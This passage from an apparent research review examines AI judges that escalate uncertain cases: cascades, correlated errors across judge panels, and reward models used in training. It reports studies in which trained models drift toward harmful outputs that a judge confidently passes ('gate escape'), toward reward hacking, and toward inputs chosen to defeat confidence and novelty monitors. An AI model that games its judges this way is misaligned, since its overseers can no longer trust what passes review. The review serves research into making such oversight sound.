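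Using several detectors together may not help much. Scores from different activation-based detectors correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 across tasks, so the detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues also found that detection usually became harder when they replaced a single Alice and Bob with groups of names. In the simpler version, the detectors had probably been picking up the name itself, at least partly, and a real deployment may have no such label. The researchers conclude that these methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use needs better detectors and more realistic tests.

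### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

A dog is plainly new to an image classifier trained on three classes that don't include dogs. It is much harder to say what is new to a language model trained on most public text, which probably includes proofs, contracts, medical notes and code in every common language. Outsiders usually can't search the training data to check. Even when a model has been trained on many examples of something, it may not be able to judge it; a model trained on thousands of research proofs may still be unable to find the mistake in one.

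It is more useful to compare a new case with those the judge has been tested on. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) does something similar for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. It measures a question's novelty against that collection, regardless of what the underlying model was trained on. For a judge, the natural reference is the calibration set. If all 500 calibration cases are short factual answers, a ten-page proof counts as unfamiliar, because nobody has measured the judge's error rate on proofs. The supervisor could escalate the proof even at 0.99 confidence.

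This makes the question well defined, but the difficulties above remain. A proof with a new kind of subtle error may look almost identical to the proofs in the calibration set, just as the dogs looked like cats to the classifier. Conversely, a change of language or layout may move a case far from the calibration set without making it harder to judge. Developers can test for both problems by labelling some cases from a new source and checking whether the judge's error rate rises with the novelty score. If it doesn't, escalating on that score wastes reviewers' time. Even if it does, the relationship may not hold when someone chooses inputs to defeat the detector, which a later section covers.

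A language model might also have some internal sense that something is unusual. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted concepts into models' activations, and the models sometimes reported noticing them. The paper suggests that a mechanism that responds when activations differ from what the context would predict might explain this. It is unknown whether such a mechanism exists, or whether it would respond to an unfamiliar grading task as well as to an artificial change in activations.

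## Does a second AI judge catch the first one's confident errors?

A second AI judge usually does not catch the first one's confident errors. Most systems use a second judge only when the first judge's confidence is low, so the second judge never reviews the confident errors. When it does review them, it often makes the same mistakes, because language models tend to be wrong on the same cases. A second judge helps most when it can do something the first cannot, such as work through a calculation or look up a fact.

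### How a cascade works

A cascade is a series of judges, usually ordered from cheapest to most expensive, in which each judge passes the cases it is unsure about to the next. JEV and GPT-6 form one, as did the three judges that Jung and colleagues calibrated. A human can be the last judge, reviewing only the cases that every AI judge was unsure about.

If a cheap judge reviews every case at a cost of *a* each and escalates a share *e* to an expensive judge that costs *b* per case, the average cost per case is *a* + *e*·*b*. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 about $12, so nearly all the combined cost comes from the escalated cases.

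Li and colleagues tested this cascade on 1,610 pairs of responses, with a threshold of 0.9 they had chosen using 96 other pairs. RewardBench covers mostly ordinary chat, safety and reasoning, while JudgeBench has harder questions in mathematics, code and logic.

| Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
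| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31% | 41% |

Overall, the cascade was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. A cascade can beat its stronger judge because it keeps the cheaper judge's confident verdicts, some of which are right where the stronger judge would have been wrong. But wrong labels may account for some of the lead. JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 29 of 400 RewardBench pairs. A member of the research team re-judged those 29 without seeing the labels or verdicts, and sided with GPT-6 on 17 and JEV on 5. The safer conclusion is that the cascade roughly matched GPT-6's accuracy for less money.

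The savings shrink when the cheap judge is weak. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sets of hard questions, the cascade had the same accuracy as GPT-6, 90.2%, while JEV alone reached 76.1%. To match GPT-6, the cascade had to escalate 74% of the pairs, and it saved only a quarter of the fee. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast judges like JEV, describes a judge with near-chance accuracy whose cascade escalated 92 to 100% of cases, which leaves almost nothing to save.

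### Two ways a cascade can fail

A cascade can accept a confident error from the cheap judge, or it can escalate a case that the stronger judge then gets wrong. In the results above, JEV was wrong on about 146 of the 1,610 pairs, and the cascade escalated 85% of those errors, which leaves about 22 confident errors that it accepted. The cascade as a whole was wrong on about 106 pairs, so the other 84 or so, about four fifths, were escalated pairs that GPT-6 got wrong. A higher threshold could remove some of the 22 but would not fix the 84, which need a better second judge or a human.

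Two of Li and colleagues' other tests show these failures separately. In one, they paired right and wrong answers and varied the writing style. The AUROC of JEV's confidence was 0.84 when the styles matched and 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Among verdicts with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, JEV was wrong on 7 of 136 when the styles matched and 26 of 151 when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Style hardly affected GPT-6, so it could have corrected many of these errors, but a threshold of 0.9 would not have sent them to it. With a threshold of 0.99, the cascade matched GPT-6 but escalated 76% of these pairs.

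The other test used the free-text replies with no evidence attached, which JEV had judged confidently but with near-chance accuracy. GPT-5.4, a much more expensive judge, was right on only 56% of them, with an average confidence of 0.96. Escalating these cases to GPT-5.4 would have gained almost nothing, and because its confidence was so high, few of its mistakes would have reached a human.

A stronger judge can also be worse at flagging its own errors. When each judge judged each pair once, 41% of GPT-6's errors on RewardBench and 25% on JudgeBench had a confidence of at least 0.9. The shares were 21% and 12% for JEV, and 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

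Having GPT-6 check JEV's most confident verdicts would have changed very little. JEV reported a confidence of 1 on 2,332 of its judgments on public benchmarks, and about 51 of those disagreed with the label. The two judges either both agreed or both disagreed with the label on all but 2 of the 2,332, so GPT-6 could have corrected at most 2 of the 51. Many of the 51 are probably labelling errors, where JEV's verdict was right and should stand.

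### How many judges is a panel worth?

Another approach is to ask several judges about every case and take the majority verdict. The argument for it goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority verdict becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

Independence is the weak point. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. To measure how far they depart from this, write 1 for each case a judge gets wrong and 0 for each case it gets right, then compute the correlation between the two lists. With a correlation of 0.39, both judges are wrong on

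0.04 + 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 10% of cases.

The effective number of judges converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. Let k judges have similar error rates and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, and let σ² be the variance of one judge's errors. The share of judges who are wrong on a case then has variance

(σ² / k) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

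n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39,

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 9 / 4.12 ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise n above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports results for nine models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The majority verdict of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair.

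Some of this overlap comes from hard cases, which any judge is more likely to get wrong. Kohli allowed for this by simulating independent judges with the same error rates at each of three levels of human disagreement, and they reached about 94%. But a case that people find easy can be hard for every model, so this adjustment probably misses some of the shared difficulty. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

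Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same quantity for several panels that chose between paired responses:

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two sets of instructions (10 judges) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (3 judges) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (11 judges) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

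The three leading models were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues did not find the cause. Adjusting for each pair's difficulty for the small models made little difference, and a short round of reinforcement learning on small models did not increase their correlation.

The effective number shows how much evidence the votes contain. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but these are not 1,000 independent observations. On one type of question, treating them as independent made a difference between two sets of responses look statistically significant in 28% of samples where a test that counted each pair once found no significant difference. The effective number does not measure accuracy. The panel of eleven has a higher effective number than the three leading models, but on the same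 400 pairs it was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three.

### Do other judges repeat the most confident errors?

A cascade depends on the first judge's confident errors, which an average correlation mixes with all the others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined confident errors directly in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They had JEV and three lower-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek rate essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. Each language model was still at least 16 times as expensive as JEV. They then took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets and checked how the other judges had rated the same 84 cases.

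The three models repeated JEV's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts, or 96%. If the errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 50%, based on how often each model gave that answer to other submissions with the same criterion and human rating. More expensive models from the same companies repeated it 95% of the time. The most confident errors of another fast judge, Perplexity's Decider, were repeated 87% of the time, against an expected 48%.

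Many of these errors are open to dispute. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors. JEV and the three language models also tended to give lower ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, every AI judge lacked the same information, and adding another judge could not supply it.

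As a result, cascades that started with JEV saved money but gained little accuracy. When one of the three lower-priced models was the second judge, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the threshold on the test data. But on seven of the nine datasets, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half its cost.

GPT-6 did much better on JudgeBench, where it corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. It repeated the other 15, which is still about three times as many as expected if the two judges' errors were independent. The difference probably lies in the task. JEV returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning, while GPT-6 can work through a mathematics or logic problem before it answers. Extra reasoning is much less useful for a rating that depends on an unwritten convention.

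A developer can therefore choose a second judge by what it adds to the first. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a small labelled sample to measure how much each candidate improves predictions once the other judges' verdicts are known. They treat a judge that adds nothing as a copy, and one that helps only on some kinds of case as a specialist to be called only for those. On a set of pairs that tests instruction-following, three or four judges chosen this way were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the best single judge and 66.9% for simply combining all seven. On a set of user votes between chatbots, no second judge was worth adding.

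### When disagreement is a reason to call a human

A panel of AI judges is much more likely to be wrong when its members disagree. In Kohli's experiment, the majority verdict was right on 90.9% of the 319 pairs where all nine models agreed, and on 63.1% of the other 681. Sending every disagreement to a person would have caught about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but people would have had to review 68% of the pairs, and they disagree about many of those too.

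A human verdict adds little when the disagreement comes from the question itself. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, divides a judge's uncertainty into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement among experts + the judge's ignorance of what experts think

Suppose a judge predicts that experts will split evenly on each of two cases. On the first, 50 experts have already given their opinions and split 25 to 25. No expert has given an opinion on the second. The total uncertainty is the same for both, but one more opinion would teach us quite a lot about the second case and almost nothing about the first.

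Lail tested this on sentence pairs from the same collection that Kohli used. Sending a tenth of the cases for more human labels removed 83% more error when Lail ranked the cases by ignorance rather than total uncertainty. But choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, so the test supports the principle more than Lail's way of estimating ignorance.

Disagreements also don't need a human when the same judge is nearly always right in them. On JudgeBench, a person re-examined 69 disputes between JEV and GPT-6 and sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on 1, with no clear answer on the rest. A system could accept GPT-6's verdict in such cases. A human is most useful when neither judge has a clear record of being right and the question has an answer the human can find.

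Developers can also lose this signal by making judges agree more. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer scoring instructions, written without human labels, made AI judges agree more with each other but no more with people. A system that escalates disagreements would then send fewer cases to humans, even though the verdicts were no closer to human judgment.

### What agreement proves

Agreement between judges is good evidence only to the extent that they would have disagreed if the verdict were wrong. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small open models whether factual claims were true, after changing a number or a name in some of them. They counted how often all three models accepted a false claim that GPT-4o could recognise as false. For changed numbers, this happened 15.9% of the time, about three times the rate expected if the models' errors were independent. For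 changed names, it happened only 3.1% of the time, but that was 18 times the expected rate.

Escalating only the claims that judges disagree on cannot catch these errors, because the judges agree on them. In tests on all the claims with changed numbers, 20% of the false ones still got through when only disagreements were checked further. Zhou and Lin then gave the same three judges a trusted passage about each claim that most of them had accepted, and none of the false claims got through. The judges had lacked the relevant fact and could see the contradiction once they had it.

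That is close to a best case, because each passage directly contradicted the false claim. With passages from a simple search tool, the judges accepted 1.6% of false scientific claims, down from 21.1%, but they also accepted fewer true claims, 29.5% instead of 59.5%. Passages can also do harm when a false claim contradicts itself. Giving the judges a passage for every claim raised the share of such claims they accepted from about 1% to 14%.

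A stronger judge can catch some unanimous errors if the system consults it even when the first judges agree. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested a rule that passes a proof only when three judges all pass it. Across 1,000 graded proofs, the rule passed 45 that a human had failed. GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of these without seeing the earlier grades and agreed with the human on 15. If the human was right each time, the extra check would have caught 60% of the errors in those 25 proofs.

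Agreement between judges is stronger evidence that they are right when each judge solves the problem itself. Two judges that both get a pass-or-fail verdict wrong will always agree, but two that both get a calculation wrong will agree only if they reach the same wrong number. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that choosing the answer most models reached could work better than using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. That advantage depends on the models making different errors. Models trained on similar data can share a misconception without coordinating (a later section covers deliberate concealment), and a panel used in training will reward answers that reflect its shared misconception.

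## What happens when a model is trained against a judge that can abstain?

Training rewards whatever the judge passes, so it can make a model produce more of the bad outputs that the judge confidently passes. Escalation doesn't prevent this, because it corrects the judge only where the judge is unsure. In the small experiments run so far, the outcome depended on the form of the reward. When researchers used a judge's probability as the reward, harmful outputs that the judge confidently passed became less common, though they usually declined more slowly than other harmful outputs. These confidently passed outputs became more common when researchers turned the same probability into a yes-or-no reward.

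### Why optimisation finds confident errors

Suppose the judge is confidently wrong about 1% of a model's outputs, all of them bad outputs that it passes. A person who reads one output at random has a 1% chance of meeting such an error. If the model writes 100 independent candidates, the chance that at least one is a confident error is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the judge scores a bad candidate above the good ones, it selects the bad one. The error rate measured on ordinary outputs can therefore be far lower than the error rate on outputs the judge selects.

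*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested best-of-N sampling on school mathematics problems. A small language model generated N answers to each problem, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates per problem. A bigger batch has more right answers, but also more wrong answers that the reward model overrates. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

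Training has a similar effect, spread over many steps. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several responses to each prompt, the judge scores them, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a rare confident error gets a high score, it becomes slightly more likely to appear in later groups and be rewarded again. Developers usually subtract a penalty, known as a KL penalty, for moving too far from the original model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without it the model may drift and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. But the penalty applies to any large change in behaviour, including improvements.

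A single bad score can also distort the rewards of the other replies in its group. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. One of the four replies is short and useful and scores 8. Another is long, repetitive and full of bold type, and scores 20. The average score is 9, so the useful reply gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66.

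### What reward should an escalated output get?

Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and escalates when it is unsure. The developer can drop escalated outputs from training, penalise them with a reward of 0, or have a human review them and use the human's verdict to set the reward. The table assumes the human is always right.

| Output | Drop | Penalise | Pay the human's verdict |
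|---|---|---|---|
| Good, judge confidently passes it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good, judge unsure | no effect | 0 | 1 |
| Bad, judge unsure | no effect | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, judge confidently passes it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dropping the outputs the judge abstains on takes the least work. In the example above, removing the long reply lowers the group average to about 5.3, which gives the useful reply a positive advantage. But the model learns nothing from cases that are hard for the judge, and a bad output is penalized less if the judge is unsure about it than if the judge confidently fails it.

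Pan and colleagues propose a softer version that multiplies each advantage by a weight that approaches zero as the reward model's uncertainty grows, so the long reply has almost no direct effect. However, they still subtract the average of the whole group, including the long reply's 20, so the useful reply keeps a negative advantage. They claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their reported experiments only test how well the uncertainty predicts errors on fixed data, without training a model on the adjusted rewards.

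If escalated outputs receive no reward, the model learns to avoid whatever makes the judge unsure, including good but unusual work such as a correct proof by an unfamiliar method. It can also increase its reward by writing in a style that makes the judge confident, whether or not the content is correct.

Using the human's verdict as the reward for escalated responses avoids both problems, but if a judge escalated a fifth of the 76,800 responses in one of Lee and colleagues' training runs, humans would have to review about 15,000 of them. Researchers have therefore tried replacing the human with a stronger AI model.

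None of the three choices changes the reward for a bad output that the judge confidently passes. No other bad output earns a reward, so training favours these over other bad outputs.

### Training two models against JEV

Lee and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. Harmful requests made up 40% of the prompts, and the rest were borderline or ordinary.

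JEV estimated the probability that a response was harmful. Lee and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95% of JEV's confident verdicts were right on 100 labelled responses.

Before training, on a larger labelled set, JEV confidently judged 30 of 267 harmful responses harmless, as mentioned in the first section, but never confidently flagged a harmless response. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have cut these misses to 5, but JEV would have escalated 63% of all responses.

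Lee and colleagues compared six rewards for responses to harmful requests:

- JEV's probability that the response is harmless, 1 − p.
- The same, plus a reward for helpful answers to the other prompts.
- A yes-or-no version of JEV's verdict, which pays 1 if p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
- JEV's probability when it is confident, and a yes-or-no verdict from GPT-4o mini when it is not.
- GPT-4o mini's yes-or-no verdict on every response.
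- The probability from WildGuard, an open safety classifier, in place of JEV's.

Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, labelled responses for measurement only. From these labels, Lee and colleagues computed the amount of passed harm, which is confident misses as a percentage of all responses to harmful requests, and its share, which is confident misses as a percentage of harmful responses. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 in four of the Llama runs, using Qwen3Guard's labels.

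| Reward | Harmful responses | Amount of passed harm | Share of harm that JEV passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.5% → 0.5% | 14% → 18% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.7% → 1.3% | 13% → 32% |
| Yes or no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.4% → 3.9% | 14% → 24% |
| Yes or no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.0% → 3.7% | 10% → 30% |

The share of harmful output that JEV confidently missed rose in all four runs, so the amount is needed to tell them apart. Under the probability reward, training removed the harm that JEV caught faster than the harm it missed, so the misses became a larger part of a smaller total. Under the yes-or-no reward, confident misses became more common, rising by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. This growth in the amount of bad output that a judge confidently passes is called gate escape.

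Eleven runs used JEV's probability, and four of those also used the helpfulness reward. The amount fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. The share rose in nine.

Ordinary safety measurements would not have revealed the escape. In the second yes-or-no run, harmful responses fell by more than a third while confident misses nearly doubled. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Llama complied with 28.7% of requests before training and about 16.5% after training with the yes-or-no reward.

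The difference probably arises because a yes-or-no reward hides small improvements. A plain refusal with p = 0.01 and an evasive reply with p = 0.40 both earn 1, so the reward doesn't push the model from the second towards the first. With the probability reward, they earn 0.99 and 0.60. Even a confident miss with p = 0.05 earns slightly less than a plain refusal, which matters because GRPO responds to differences in reward within a group. Under the yes-or-no reward, all eight responses got the same score in 92% of the groups for harmful requests, so the model learned nothing from those groups. Under the probability reward, this happened in 70 to 75% of Llama's groups. However, Lee and colleagues ran the yes-or-no version of JEV only on Llama, and the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health requests.

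Escalating to GPT-4o mini did not clearly help. With escalation, passed harm rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but all four changes were small enough to be chance. GPT-4o mini was also a poor substitute for a human. Among the responses JEV was unsure about, it caught 7 of the 9 that people called harmful, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. At the end of training with escalation, Llama refused 50% and 39% of a set of safe but borderline requests in the two runs, compared with 26% and 16% without escalation. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, caught 8 of the 9 harmful responses and flagged 26% of the harmless ones, so a better reviewer might have avoided some of these refusals.

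With WildGuard as the judge, passed harm barely changed according to Qwen3Guard's labels, but in one run it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% according to gpt-oss-120b's. Most of the responses behind that rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a developer who measured escape with Qwen3Guard alone would have missed the rise.

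### What people found in the passed responses

Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs trained with the probability reward. They examined 60 that JEV had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and the final human label was "harmful" for only 8. The amounts in the table above are therefore probably several times too high. Because the audit covered only those last steps, it can't show whether human-judged confident misses rose or fell during training.

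The final human labels marked 10 confidently passed responses as harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one. This fits the earlier finding that a second judge tends to repeat the first one's confident errors. But the two human labelers often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the ten responses was labeled harmful by both, so the stronger judges may have been right about some of them.

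The models were also small by current standards, and each main condition had only two runs. A more capable model, or one trained for longer, might find confident errors that these models missed.

The probability reward made the models safer overall. With the added helpfulness reward, Llama's compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to 1.7% in one run and 3.3% in the other. On everyday prompts, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's in 59% and 53% of comparisons. When Llama was trained without the helpfulness reward, the judge preferred the original model's answers more often at every checkpoint.

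### Asking a stronger judge about unfamiliar cases

JEV escalates when its probability is too close to one half. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, instead escalate when a case is far from the reward model's training data. Their reward model compares two responses to the same prompt, and they trained it on 6,766 human preferences. A final layer turns each comparison into a list of features φ and computes

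u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ),

where λ is a scaling factor and the matrix Σ is small in directions of feature space that the training data covered well. Suppose λ is 1 and φ has length 1. In a well-covered direction where Σ is 0.01, u is about 1.005. In a direction with little data, where Σ is 1, u is 1.41. A threshold of 1.3 would escalate the second comparison even if the reward model strongly preferred one response. The method, called SNGP, also constrains the network's weights to help keep dissimilar inputs apart in feature space.

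As with Lail's method in the previous section, the aim is to escalate cases where the judge lacks knowledge, rather than questions with no clear answer. If two familiar responses are equally good, u stays low and the system does not escalate the case.

Xu and colleagues compare pairs because human preferences don't determine the absolute level of a score. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the preferences unchanged. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison but give very different scores, and the gap would look like uncertainty.

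When u exceeds the threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, picks the better response or declares a tie, and its verdict replaces the reward model's. Each response's advantage is its average margin over the other responses to the same prompt. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of whether a judge can tell substance from style:

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
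|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The benefit was smaller in training. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with different amounts of escalation and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The win rate was 29.8% when 18% of pairs were escalated based on uncertainty, 28.5% when about as many were escalated at random, and 28.1% when none were. At lower rates, random escalation did worse than none. Results on another benchmark, MT-Bench, were mixed, and one of the random runs tied for the best average score.

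These results show that escalating pairs by distance works better than escalating them at random. They don't show whether the trained model moved towards outputs that the reward model confidently misjudged, because Xu and colleagues did not measure confident errors during training. The researchers suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people and adding their answers to the reward model's training data. That would help the reward model stay accurate as the trained model's outputs change, but finding the reward model's confident errors would still require an audit.

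### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

An older approach trains several reward models and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested it on human comparisons of summaries. With 4,096 labels chosen each way, labelling the cases with the most disagreement improved the models no more than labelling random ones. It should have improved them more if disagreement were a good measure of uncertainty. In a separate test, the correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models were too similar, because they had fine-tuned all of them from one pretrained language model.

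In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) later found that ensembles worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs, but the trained model could still exploit errors that all the members shared.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores. Suppose five reward models score a bad response 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2, and all five score a good response 7.

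- The average is 7.6 for the bad response and 7 for the good one, so the bad one wins.
- The lowest score is 2 for the bad response and 7 for the good one, so the good one wins.
- The average minus a penalty for disagreement, here a tenth of the variance, is 6.6 for the bad response and 7 for the good one, so the good one wins.

The last two are called pessimistic because they lower the reward when the models disagree. If the fifth model had also given the bad response a 9, that response would have won under every rule.

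Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

effective reward = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where r is each model's score and β controls the pessimism. For the bad response above, a β of 10 gives 7.2, close to the average, and a β of 1 gives 3.6. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score, 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

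Choosing a rule therefore requires assuming how wrong the reward models could be. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and they stress that the penalty helps only if the uncertainty is well calibrated. The weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found makes this doubtful for ensembles. With five models, the variance estimate also has a typical error of about 71%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates a response by 3 points, the scores are the same as if the response were 3 points better and the judges were right. No calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer.

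They also work out how much selection can exploit the error that remains after averaging. If v bounds the spread of that error and its extreme values are no more common than in a bell curve with variance v, the best of K candidates is overrated by at most

√(2v · log K)

on average, apart from any error common to all responses to the prompt. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this limit by 73%. Adding judges lowers it, but much less if their errors are correlated. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, as in the panel from the previous section, the limit falls by about a third. Nine independent judges would cut it by two thirds.

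Results from 2026 are mixed on whether pessimism improves on a plain average. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The plain average picked a right answer for 10.0% of the problems, and the lowest-score rule and the disagreement penalty each did so for 10.8%, a difference well within chance. The best single judge picked a right answer for 7.5%. However, the model that wrote the answers was very weak, and only about 37% of the problems had a right answer among the 32.

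Yu and colleagues got a large benefit from a different penalty. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from each score. Unfamiliar responses are harder to predict, so they lose more. The table gives accuracy with 512 candidates:

| Selection by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Hard reasoning |
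|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On two of the three sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best. Part of the benefit therefore came from relying less on a poor reward model, and the penalty might help less with a good one. Both experiments also selected among finished responses, whereas a model trained against the penalty could learn to make wrong answers look typical (the next section covers inputs chosen to defeat such signals).

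Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more conservative training can increase reward hacking. They first trained a model on human preferences, varying how tightly they held it to its original behaviour, then trained it against an ensemble of three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose from 31 under the loosest constraint to 43 and then 146 under the tightest. But the constraint restricts the model and does not lower uncertain rewards, as pessimistic scoring does, so the result provides little evidence about pessimistic scoring.

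The evidence is also limited to three settings and one family of models. Sahoo and colleagues say that conservative training makes a model's responses less varied and less familiar to the reward models. But their measurements show almost no difference in variety before the second stage of training, and the most conservative model's responses were closer to the reward models' training data. They compute the hacking measure from the gap between reward and true accuracy, which reached about −3 million in one run. This may have happened because they divide each reward by its starting value, which could have been near zero.

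## Do confidence and novelty signals survive inputs chosen to defeat them?

Confidence and novelty signals mostly don't survive inputs chosen to defeat them. Scores that work well on natural inputs can do worse than guessing once someone selects or alters the inputs for this purpose. Defences recover part of the loss, but they usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, reduce coverage or take more computing time. Most of the measurements come from image classifiers, and there is less evidence on language-model judges. A user might try to get a forbidden reply past a filter, but ordinary training can also put similar pressure on these signals without anyone intending it.

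### Why a working signal can fail

Calibration describes an average over a set of cases, so a perfectly calibrated judge can still be wrong on most cases of one kind, like the long proofs in an earlier example. An opponent who finds such a kind can submit only those cases, and the judge's accuracy then falls sharply while its confidence stays high.

A novelty detector makes this harder, because the opponent now needs an input that the judge gets wrong and the detector accepts. But the detector is also learned from examples and makes its own errors. CORE, the best detector in the earlier comparison, accepted 59% of unfamiliar images, even though nobody had chosen them to fool it.

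Some networks are also provably confident about very strange inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks whose units output zero for negative values and pass positive values on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. If we take almost any input and keep scaling it up, it eventually stays inside one region, where the gap between the logits grows with distance. Suppose the logits at distance t are 2t for "pass" and t for "fail". The probability of "pass" is

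1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ),

which is 0.73 at t = 1 and 0.99995 at t = 10. A confidence threshold can't catch these inputs, because the confidence is close to 1.

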